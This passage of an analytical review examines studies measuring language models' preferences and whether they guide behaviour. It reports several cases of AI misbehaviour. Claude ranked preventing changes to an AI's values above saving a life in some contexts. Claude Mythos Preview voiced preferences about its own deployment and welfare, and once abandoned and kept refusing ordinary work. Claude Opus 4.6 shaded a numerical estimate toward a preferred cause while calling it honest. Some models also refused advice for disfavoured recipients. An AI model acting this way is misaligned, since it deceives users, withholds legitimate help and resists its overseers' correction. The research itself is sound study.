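In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues returned to measuring utilities. They chose 50 outcomes in six areas: human life, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own future, and world events such as nuclear war. With so few outcomes, they could ask about every pair in both orders, ten times each. They fitted Thurstone's model separately in each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero.

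The overall order was much the same in every context. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. But a high correlation over such a varied list can hide large changes in part of it. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes involved averting one death or adding a year of life in each of seven regions. If these 14 were next to each other in the ranking, and a change of context exactly reversed their order while leaving everything else in place, the overall correlation would still be 0.96.

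The average changes were not that extreme, but rankings within an area did shift. For human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was 0.42 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B. Across all models and areas, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The typical change was modest, at 2.5 places out of 50. World events moved least, which is unsurprising because the list includes outcomes as extreme as nuclear war. Comparisons with the Reddit context produced the largest shifts.

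| Model | Country comparisons that differed between contexts, out of 60 | Outcomes that changed rank | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68× |

Some of these shifts matter for safety. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a single death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who tested only the essay could have reported that Claude puts its own values before human lives, even though the neutral question showed no sign of this.

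The last column of the table gives the change in exchange rates. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median result, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. The typical change between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55. Part of the 2.47 must be sampling error, because the largest of five noisy estimates exceeds the smallest even when nothing has changed. The ratio also becomes very unstable when an outcome is worth about as much as "no change", because the calculation then divides by nearly zero. For Mistral, one pair in twenty changed by a factor of more than 155.

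These ratios compare utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates compare quantities. Trhlik and colleagues found that the utility of saving a life, relative to that of $1 million or $100 million, varied by a factor of about 1.9 across contexts, and they describe this as the monetary equivalent of a life nearly doubling. But a ratio of utilities is not a price. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1.0 on the invented curve from before, which has a slope of 0.4. If the utility of a life rises from 1.0 to 1.9, its price rises from $1 million to $9.5 million. On a steeper curve, the price would rise less. So we can't infer from the figure of 2.47 how far the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would move, though there is little reason to expect that rate to be steadier than the ratio of utilities, because calculating it involves an exponential.

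### When the model may decline to choose

A more basic problem with the rate for lives is that the model had to favour someone. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues used. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. When the researchers added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

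Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values came from the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated something like this result, noting that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. They treat the forced choices as evidence of preferences the model doesn't report. Both interpretations fit a model that treats lives as equal when it can but tends to favor one side when it must choose. Similarly, we wouldn't normally say that a person who always calls heads in a coin toss values heads more than tails.

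A better test would have GPT-4o choose between nationalities when favoring one means saving fewer people, such as one Japanese person instead of five Americans. If it were only breaking a tie, it should save the five Americans, with or without a midpoint on the scale. If it valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should save the Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings for each country and did not estimate exchange rates, so their result is more direct evidence against the claim that GPT-4o ranks nationalities than against the ten-to-one ratio.

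The models' answers to surveys of cultural values were similarly unstable. Five models answered 180 questions from international opinion polls. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of a phrase, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural style, for instance by stressing the individual or the group. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the result for three of six cultural dimensions. So did casting the model as a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers coach, although people in these roles have no obvious reason to disagree about what makes a good letter.

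### May a preference depend on the task?

People would fail many of these tests too. Khan and colleagues borrowed several of their variations from research showing that people's judgements change when they see options side by side, have to justify an answer, or get a scale with more points. People can also be insensitive to numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. We can't calculate a sensible price per bird from those figures, but they are good evidence that the respondents wanted the birds to live.

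A preference may also depend on the task for good reason. Someone writing a travel video and an encyclopedia entry might recommend Brazil in one and Switzerland in the other without changing their mind, because the audiences want different things. In most of Trhlik and colleagues' contexts, the model writes on a user's behalf, so its text is weak evidence of its own preferences. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects.

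This defence is convincing for questions about which country has better vibes, but less convincing for life expectancy, where the answer should be the same in a school essay and a Reddit post. It is also hard to see why the relative value of saving a life in two regions should depend on the medium. An interpretationist can accept a preference that varies with context if the variation is easy to describe, as it is for the common shift towards the Global South in video scripts. Claude's greater concern for an AI's values when it writes school essays doesn't meet that standard, at least until someone can predict which other tasks would bring it out.

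The coarse ranking of outcomes holds up best when the context changes. Large models rank saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt, in every context tried so far, and these rankings predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit. That is enough to make the ranking a real pattern in Dennett's sense, though most people's writing shows the same pattern. The order of similar outcomes, such as deaths averted in different regions, may be just as regular within one question format, but a claim about that order has to specify the format. There is no good evidence that a model's exchange rate between outcomes stays fixed from one task to another, so "GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives" at most describes the model's answers to one kind of forced choice.

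Mazeika and colleagues' larger claim, that models have values which guide what they do, needs a different kind of evidence. In all these experiments, the model only had to name the outcome it preferred, not act on that preference.

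## Choosing tasks that must then be done

People sometimes say they would choose the harder of two jobs, then reconsider when they learn they will have to do it. The experiments in which models ranked kayaks, deaths averted and sums of money did not test for this, because nothing happened after the models answered. One remedy is to let a model choose between two tasks and make it do the one it picks.

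Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model reads two tasks, writes A or B on the first line, and then starts on the task it chose. The researchers call the results revealed preferences and take no position on whether models have experiences.

### From choices to Elo scores

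To turn the choices into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking things by paired comparisons. It is the logistic random utility model with an added term for position. If task i is listed first and task j second, the probability of choosing i is

P(i over j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j + α))),

where β_i and β_j are the scores of the tasks and α is the advantage of being listed first. The researchers multiplied the scores by 400/ln(10), or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale that chess players use. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 600 means odds of about 32 to one, or a 97 per cent chance of being chosen.

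The order of the two tasks was random, and estimating α separates its effect from the scores. The effect was very large for some models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured the first of two occupational tasks by 964 points, equivalent to odds of 257 to one. If a model nearly always picks the first task, we can learn very little about which tasks it prefers, whatever the correction. Position had much less effect on models that reason before answering. Their average bias on occupational tasks was about 100 points, compared with 417 for the others.

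### Long lists and short lists

In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically, and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, inventing funny meanings for acronyms, and composing one-sentence metaphors. For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160.

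A model that picks the shorter list may just be avoiding long answers, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that took the same amount of text. For each task, they fitted a curve relating the probability of choosing the shorter version to the number of tokens it required. They averaged each curve over the model's usual range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious.

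This gap grew with the models' scores on a general capability index. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason first and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, though the second figure could be chance in so small a group. The more capable reasoning models were more likely to choose both short tedious lists and long creative ones.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a model that avoided mistakes and was indifferent to boredom would produce much the same gap. All three tedious tasks have right or wrong answers, and the prompt forbids showing any working. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will complete a list of 80 without errors 45 per cent of the time and a list of 160 only 20 per cent of the time. A crossword clue can be weak, but it can't be wrong in the same way. An experiment could separate the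 two explanations with a dull task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out one word 160 times.

### Which questions models choose to answer

The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. The researchers took 180 from a public collection of questions posted on Quora, a question-and-answer website, with 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. They wrote the other 20 and called them "leisure" questions. Each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. The two questions in a pair always came from different categories.

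The leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, followed by concept explanations and troubleshooting. All 20 models avoided ethical judgements and requests for recommendations. The best and worst categories were typically more than 600 Elo points apart. The models ranked the categories similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79.

The preference for leisure depends on how the researchers wrote those questions. They first asked each model for 20 pieces of writing on any topic, in any style. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 84 per cent of the 400 pieces "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. Llama then read such pieces and wrote questions that might have prompted them, imitating the casual style of Quora. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special.

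So the leisure questions call for the kind of text that models already tend to write. Choosing them may show only that models favour familiar answers, which would be useful to know but wouldn't show that they want time off. The fungi question could also count as a request to explain a concept, the most popular of the nine ordinary categories. And a language model wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. The comparison would have been fairer if Llama had rewritten the ordinary questions too.

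The printed prompt for the essays doesn't mention free time either. A separate prompt told the models they had free time and gave them a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run simple simulations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. What a model chooses to do evidently depends on whether someone has asked it to write, so exploring contemplative questions is at best one of the things models do in their free time.

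Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also looked for features that made a question attractive, using an expanded set of 514 questions. The models labelled each question on 15 features, and the researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Scope for a very helpful answer added 204 points, while a high risk of harm subtracted 120 and explicit obscenity subtracted 463.

Questions scored 310 points lower when the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise equally attractive one about 14 per cent of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, in which the model avoids the question instead of flattering the user. But the models always answered one of the two questions, and the study did not test whether they softened the truth when they chose the uncomfortable one. A model that prefers to give welcome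 answers, like a doctor who would rather give good news, isn't sycophantic unless that preference affects what it tells people.

The labels are also uncertain. The models agreed only moderately about which questions involved an uncomfortable truth, and their instructions called this feature "honesty tension", a name the researchers later changed. The aversion remained when the researchers used the majority's labels instead of each model's own, though this was one of the features most affected by the choice of labels.

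### Occupational tasks

The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real work in 44 occupations, with 20 tasks from each of nine sectors. Each model was given 720 pairs of tasks. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, while real estate, retail and finance ranked low. The models agreed less than they had about questions, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6 between their rankings of the sectors.

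To save money, the researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens. The models had no information about this limit when they chose, so it shouldn't have affected their choices. A bigger problem is that the researchers told the model in the prompt that some tasks came with reference files, which it would receive "at the time of completion", but then told it to begin work immediately. If real-estate tasks rely on such files more than scientific ones do, the ranking may partly reflect which tasks the model could start without them. The researchers acknowledge that features other than the sector could explain these preferences.

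More capable models made fewer circular choices among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the share of circular triples. Their preferences were also stronger for both questions and occupational tasks, meaning that the fitted probabilities were further from 50–50. This matches what Mazeika and colleagues found with hypothetical outcomes. However, position bias also produces circular choices, and weaker models often have more of it. When the researchers left out models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for occupational tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of 13 models.

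### Is the task a stake?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues compare their design to incentive-compatible experiments, in which people do best by choosing what they really prefer. In their design, the task takes the place of money. We could learn a good deal about a teenager in the same way, by offering a choice between washing the dishes and mowing the lawn and then insisting on the chore they picked. This works because we already know that chores take time and effort that people would rather spend on something else.

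We don't know whether language models care which task they perform. A longer list requires more computation, but the researchers pay for it (their bill was about $800), and the model isn't tired afterwards. If a model does care, it does best by choosing the task it prefers, so the design gives it no reason to misreport its preference. But the design can't show that the model cares, and we would need to know that before calling the task a stake.

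Having to do the task could still affect the choice for another reason. Post-training often rewards an answer as a whole, so when an answer begins with a choice, training reinforces whichever choice leads to a better score for the rest. A trained model might therefore pick the task it would probably have scored well on in training, even though nobody is scoring it now.

This would explain many of the results. Long lists of conversions offer more chances to make a mistake. Recommendations need current information about products, while a model can explain a concept from general knowledge. Human raters may mark down obscene answers and unwelcome truths. This would also explain the results of the leisure questions if, when nobody specifies a topic, models tend to write what earned good ratings.

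Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue instead that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. They point out that companies train models to do tedious work because customers want it done, and that models prefer explaining concepts to troubleshooting despite heavy training in coding. This is evidence against the idea that models prefer whatever they have practised most, but models could still prefer tasks on which they usually score well, since a model can practise something often and still get it wrong. The researchers had no access to the models before post-training, so they could not test where the preferences came from.

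An interpretationist could accept either explanation. If expected scores predicted the choices, "it prefers tasks it can do well" would describe them more briefly than a list of separate tastes for short lists, fungi and technical work, and would therefore be the better description by Dennett's standard. Researchers could easily test this by having independent judges grade a model's answers to every question, then checking whether the grades predict which questions it chooses.

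The most direct way to test whether having to do the work affects a model's choices is to remove the work and see whether the choices change. Anthropic came close to doing this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. (A system card is a company's published report on a new model's tests and risks.) The standard prompt asked the model to complete whichever of two tasks it preferred. A more casual alternative didn't ask it to do the task. Other prompts told the model that different agents would do the leftover tasks, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The correlations between the rankings from these prompts were all between 0.73 and 0.89.

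Removing the requirement to do the chosen task therefore made no more difference than other changes of wording did. Either the model answers hypothetical questions as it would real ones, or having to do the task gives it no greater stake in the choice. The comparison is imperfect because the casual prompt changed the wording as well as the requirement. But it gives little reason to think that hypothetical choices between tasks are misleading merely because the model doesn't have to do the work.

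### What Claude chooses

Anthropic used 3,600 tasks written by a language model for this test. Most were based on common uses of Claude, and 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model being tested explore a subject of its choice. A 50-round Swiss tournament paired tasks with similar records. Claude Mythos Preview favoured tasks that another model had rated as helpful, harmless and difficult.

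The model's preferences differed from its judgments of helpfulness. When the prompt asked which task was most helpful, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking by preference. In one example, the model chose to design an immersive artwork about an animal's sensory world rather than a cheap water filter, while acknowledging that the filter would be more useful. These results are hard to explain if the model simply chooses whatever sounds most helpful. Its preference for difficult tasks is also evidence against the idea that models always choose what is easy.

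Ratings of whole tasks leave the same uncertainty as the Quora labels, because difficult tasks may also be more interesting or more important. For Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic therefore wrote families of tasks that differed in only one respect, such as difficulty. It compared each version with a fixed set of other tasks and measured how the share of wins changed.

The largest effect shared by all the Claude models was an aversion to harm. They preferred slightly warm requests to both insulting and gushing ones. They also favoured harder tasks up to a point, but this preference weakened as tasks became extremely hard. The more invention a task called for, the more Mythos 5 favoured it, with no sign of a limit. This is better evidence than correlations across unrelated tasks, though Anthropic doesn't say in its description whether Mythos 5 then had to do the tasks it chose.

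Preferences varied between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8's favourite tasks were mostly technical, such as urgent debugging and mathematical reasoning. Mythos 5's favourites included inventing languages and writing a scene in which a video game's villain tries to win the player over. The least popular tasks were much the same for every model and included sabotage, harassment and breaking into other people's accounts.

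Both system cards also report stated preferences about the model's own treatment, from choices with no consequences. In 83 per cent of cases, Claude Mythos Preview said it would prefer a change it had suggested for its own welfare to saving a user several hours of work. It made the same choice in only 12 per cent of cases when the alternative was avoiding a minor harm, such as an insult to someone. The reasons models give can change what these preferences seem to mean. When Mythos 5 chose a change to its own circumstances, it argued 73 per cent of the time that the change would help users. For example, it chose to have a say in its deployment 74 per cent of the time, but this fell to 7 per cent when Anthropic excluded answers that gave this kind of reason.

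The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distrusts such results. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, he argues that Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to give approved answers when asked about itself, and *Opus 4.8 Part 2* extends this doubt to what the model said about its preferences. Choices between everyday tasks are less prone to this problem because the answer the company would approve of is less obvious. Still, a company that trains a model to seem curious will get one that picks curious-sounding tasks. Anthropic says it doesn't know how these preferences arise. It measures them while the model is in its usual assistant character, and has found that models can express very different opinions when long conversations push them out of that character.

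Several of Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had abandoned a task during ordinary work, when nobody had asked about its preferences. It said the task was too difficult and that it didn't want to continue, and it kept refusing after several more messages. These reports are anecdotes, and the company's automated monitoring did not detect the incidents. But they suggest that a model that picks hard problems from a list may not stick with them, so its choice alone may be a poor guide to how it will behave during the work.

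### Do models follow the values they state?

Other studies compare models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several scenarios for each. They call the answers to the general questions stated preferences and the answers to the scenarios revealed preferences. However, the scenarios are hypothetical too, so both are stated preferences in the sense used here.

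The researchers measured the gap as the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often its choices in the scenarios agreed with it. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two answers.

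Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and said that a self-driving car should swerve if this would kill one person instead of five, but not if it would kill two. That is stricter than counting lives, but it doesn't conflict with the model's answer about sacrificing one. Another general question asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while the scenarios told the model that it was Peter or Kate and asked whom it liked. This compares a belief about people in general with a character's choice. The model chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate, which reveals a stereotype but not a failure to follow its own values.

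Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It was higher for GPT-4.1 (0.70) than for Gemini (0.42), which they take as a sign of deeper changes in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But they calculated it from the same answers as the simple difference, so it provides no more information about the model's internal reasoning than that difference does. The measure gives extra weight to changes that start from near-certainty. A 30-point rise in support for a principle, from 50 to 80 per cent, gives a divergence of 0.19, while a 30-point fall from 99 to 69 per cent gives 0.82.

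Claude's neutral answers raise the question of how much the gap depends on forcing a choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this question with 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and protection. To measure stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values should take priority. To measure what they call revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas, such as one in which an AI system monitors a clinical trial. When a model chose an action, the researchers counted the values supporting it as preferred to those supporting the alternative. They then compared the two rankings of values, first when the models had to choose and then when the models could also answer "equal" or "depends".

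| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the two rankings | Correlation between agreement and capability |
|---|---|---|
| In neither | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| Only for stated values | Much higher for many models | 0.58 |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between stated values and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about values. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a win for one value even where the model would have answered neutrally. This suggests that much of the apparent inconsistency came from making models rank values they would otherwise have declined to rank.

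The low agreement in the last row doesn't show that models act against their values. Many of them answered "equal" or "depends" to most of the dilemmas, which left few decisions for ranking their values. A model that gave these answers 99 per cent of the time would leave only about 30 decisions for ranking 16 values. In the last column, only the protocol in the middle row supports the conclusion that more capable models are better at following their stated values.

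An AI agent in the middle of a task may have to act, and then a forced choice is a better guide to its behaviour than a choice with a neutral option. But a forced choice only shows what the model does when it has to decide. This also applies to the experiments with Quora questions and occupational tasks, which had no option for "either". A model that chose one category 97 per cent of the time clearly had a strong tendency to pick it, but those experiments didn't test whether it would have said that it didn't mind.

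Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own ranking of values and telling it to always follow the higher-ranked value. Agreement improved for a few small models but fell for many others, and fell consistently for the Claude models. This is a poor rule because it ignores how much is at stake on each side. A person who ranks privacy above protection may still read a stranger's letter to prevent a murder, so even an honest ranking would predict only some of their choices.

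## Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

Making a model do the task it picks gives it a stake only if it cares which task it does. Another test is to promise a model an outcome it has already ranked highly and see whether its work improves. We expect a boy who prefers a bicycle to a kite to tidy his room more carefully for the bicycle, but language models may not behave this way. Abels and colleagues point out that experiments have confirmed only in people that one-off choices of the kind economists use correlate with behaviour in strategic games.

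### Writing essays to save pandas

Zhou and Ackerman ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices within four groups of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and group. Saving more members of a religion, nationality or species almost always ranked above saving fewer.

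The models then entered writing competitions with short essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. According to the prompt, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. The prompt also included an instruction not to mention the prize.

In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote two entries on the same subject, one for a prize from the top third of its own ranking and one for a prize from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the prizes, and could call a tie.

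More than half of the pairs were ties. In the rest, the entry with the high-ranked prize won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of writing showed a reliable improvement.

The models had strong preferences between these prizes when they had to choose. The median gap in utility was 2.3, which means a model would choose the better prize about 99 per cent of the time if each outcome has a noise variance of 0.5. The two prizes could differ in the number of lives saved as well as in whose lives they were, so the result isn't only about odd preferences between nationalities. Even when the prize was saving 1,000 people, the models wrote no better than they did in a competition without a prize.

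### Could the test have missed an effect?

This result would mean little if the models always wrote equally well, or if the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt and had the same panel judge the new texts. They also measured 59 features of the texts, such as length and depth of argument, and counted how many changed in the direction the judges favoured.

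| What differed between the two prompts | Wins for the first (95% interval) | Features that moved in the favoured direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked prize | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 52.5% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 88.1% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 66.1% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.7% |

The plea was for "the maximum care and effort available to you". The prize, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, was the same with and without the plea. The plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. It also made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, and the extra length may explain some of the judges' approval. But a model trying harder for a prize could have made the same changes. The high-ranked prize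 lengthened those reports by fewer than two words, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same comparison shows that the models weren't already doing their best. The high-ranked prizes produced no better writing than the hospital prize without the plea (48.6 per cent of wins), but adding the plea to the hospital prize improved the writing.

The models responded to harmful prizes, so they didn't simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor. When the prize was funding for research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, the entries were worse than those written for no prize, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The high-ranked prizes still had no effect on essays when the models could reason before writing, so a lack of time to think doesn't explain the missing effect either.

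The higher-ranked side didn't generally win more often when the gap in utility was larger. The exception was the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, where it won 57.3 per cent of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, traces this to political policies. The models seem to have written worse for the policies they ranked lowest, which included a national ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty, but no better for the ones they ranked highest. A very low-ranked outcome may therefore discourage a model.

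These controls show that the judges can detect differences in quality, that the quality of the writing can change, and that the models read the offer of a prize. However, none of them shows that a prize improves the writing. The plea is an instruction, and a model that simply does what the user asks would follow it even if it had no preference for anything the sponsor offers. The harmful prizes made the writing worse, but perhaps only because companies train models not to assist with harm. It would also help to compare the models with people offered similar prizes, such as a stranger's promise to save pandas, but the experiment had no human participants.

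Zhou and Ackerman also tried tests with right and wrong answers. The models solved 57.7 per cent of a set of programming problems when offered a high-ranked prize, 59.5 per cent when offered a low-ranked one and 57.3 per cent when offered none. This is weak evidence about whether prizes motivate the models, because urging them to try harder didn't raise their scores on that test either.

### Rewards change what models choose more than how well they work

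A promised reward can affect a model's choice of task without improving its work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. Telling a model that success would earn it $1,000 raised these ratings and made the model more likely to choose that task over another. The effects on the quality of its work were mixed and differed between models.

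Discouragement affected the answers much more reliably. When the prompt described a task as meaningless or futile, the answers became shorter and worse. But one of these prompts included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try.

The models also tended to do better on tasks they rated as more motivating, with an average correlation of 0.33. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that the ratings may partly be forecasts of performance. A model that gives a low rating to counting from one to a billion may be predicting, correctly, that it will do it badly. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

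### Donation advice and refusals

Other researchers have found that a model's rankings do affect what it does for users. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. The models compared 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time, and said which had "the most positive impact on the world". In separate conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The ranking from this advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the first ranking.

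This consistency is impressive, but it isn't evidence of desire, because the two questions are nearly the same. Someone who wants to donate usually wants the money to do good. A guidebook's rankings also match its recommendations, even though a guidebook has no desires. The advice does show that a model's judgement carries over from one conversation to another, which matters to users who don't know how the model ranks charities.

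The refusals are harder to explain as the models giving the same judgement twice, because the researchers did not ask them to be less helpful about recipients they thought did less good. To get answers to the lottery question, the researchers had normally required each reply to open with a statement of compliance. Without that opening, the models often declined to advise, and the software repeated the question up to 100 times. It took more attempts to get an answer when a recipient ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

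But this pattern could also arise if the low-ranked recipients were more controversial. A model trained to stay out of controversies would then refuse more often, even without any wish to keep money from them. Slama and colleagues don't name the recipients, so readers can't check whether this is so.

In another test, much like the writing competitions, a user asked for help with a reading question in a contest and promised to donate the winnings to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest pattern, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. The recipient made no detectable difference on longer tasks that involved web searches or computer security puzzles, though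 this part of the study was too small to detect a slight one.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may override their other preferences when a user needs something done. Or the rankings may be associations learned from text, which are consistent but have little effect on behaviour.

### Giraffe spots and failed payments

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found much larger effects when a model's answer could decide the outcome directly. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet with a friend. In one version, an estimate above 30 million would send a donation to a good cause, and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. The other version swapped the causes. The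 threshold was always the model's median answer without a bet mentioned, so an unaffected model's estimate would favor the good cause half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that would help the good cause about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 per cent of the time. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised this to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying it was giving its honest best estimate.

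Moral values may not fully explain the effect. It was about as strong as in any other case when the estimate's only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, the Claude models favoured the user. Some of the bias may therefore come from guessing what the user would like, even though the user had asked for accuracy.

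Preferences also affected choices that were supposed to be random. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in new conversations to pick between two at random for a group of friends. How often GPT-5.5 picked an activity correlated with its rating at 0.82. When the model had access to a clock, which it could have used to randomize, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because it often decided what the digits meant only after looking at the time. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14.

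These experiments measure which answer a model gives, while the writing competitions measured the quality of its work. Another experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to measuring effort. They told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient with a payment tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The recipients included GiveWell, which recommends charities; The Humane League, an animal charity; and the Chinese Communist Party. The models also rated how much they would like each recipient to receive $10. The correlation between ratings and attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

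With only about 15 recipients, a correlation below roughly 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so the evidence is fairly good for Claude, borderline for GPT-5.5 and weak for Gemini. The correlations could also arise if the models gave up sooner on recipients they were wary of, without trying harder for the ones they liked. The harmful prizes had a similar effect on writing.

Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient, more often than when the researchers assigned them the same recipients. Betley and colleagues conclude that having a choice made these models more persistent. But a model with a free choice could also try a second recipient when the first payment failed, which would add attempts even if having a choice didn't make the model more persistent.

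### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things and called them all preferences. Zhou and Ackerman used forced choices between outcomes, Slama and colleagues asked which recipient did more good, and Betley and colleagues used ratings or assumed that a model would favour a good cause. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost, while the others tested leading ones. Nobody has yet tested the same models with the same outcomes in all three of a writing competition, a bet and a failing payment.

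The model also had more control over the outcome of the bet. Moving an estimate from 41 million to 36 million settles the bet, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning against an unknown number of rivals. An agent that cares about results should therefore do more to influence the bet. But this explains only part of the difference in behavior, because even a small improvement in the odds is worth having if the model loses nothing by writing a better essay, and we know of nothing it would lose.

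### Ranking something without wanting it

People often rank an outcome highly but do little to bring it about. Many of us would agree that protecting children from malaria is better than owning a second winter coat, but still buy the coat. We usually explain this by a competing desire, such as the wish to be warm or to avoid effort. When no competing desire can explain the inaction, we begin to suspect that the person was only giving an opinion.

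On the inner-state reading, if a measured utility is a desire, it should also affect how hard the model works for an outcome. The writing competitions are good evidence that the model has no desire that is active whenever the outcome is at stake. But the model could still have a state that only ranks outcomes, which would be enough to produce the consistent choices.

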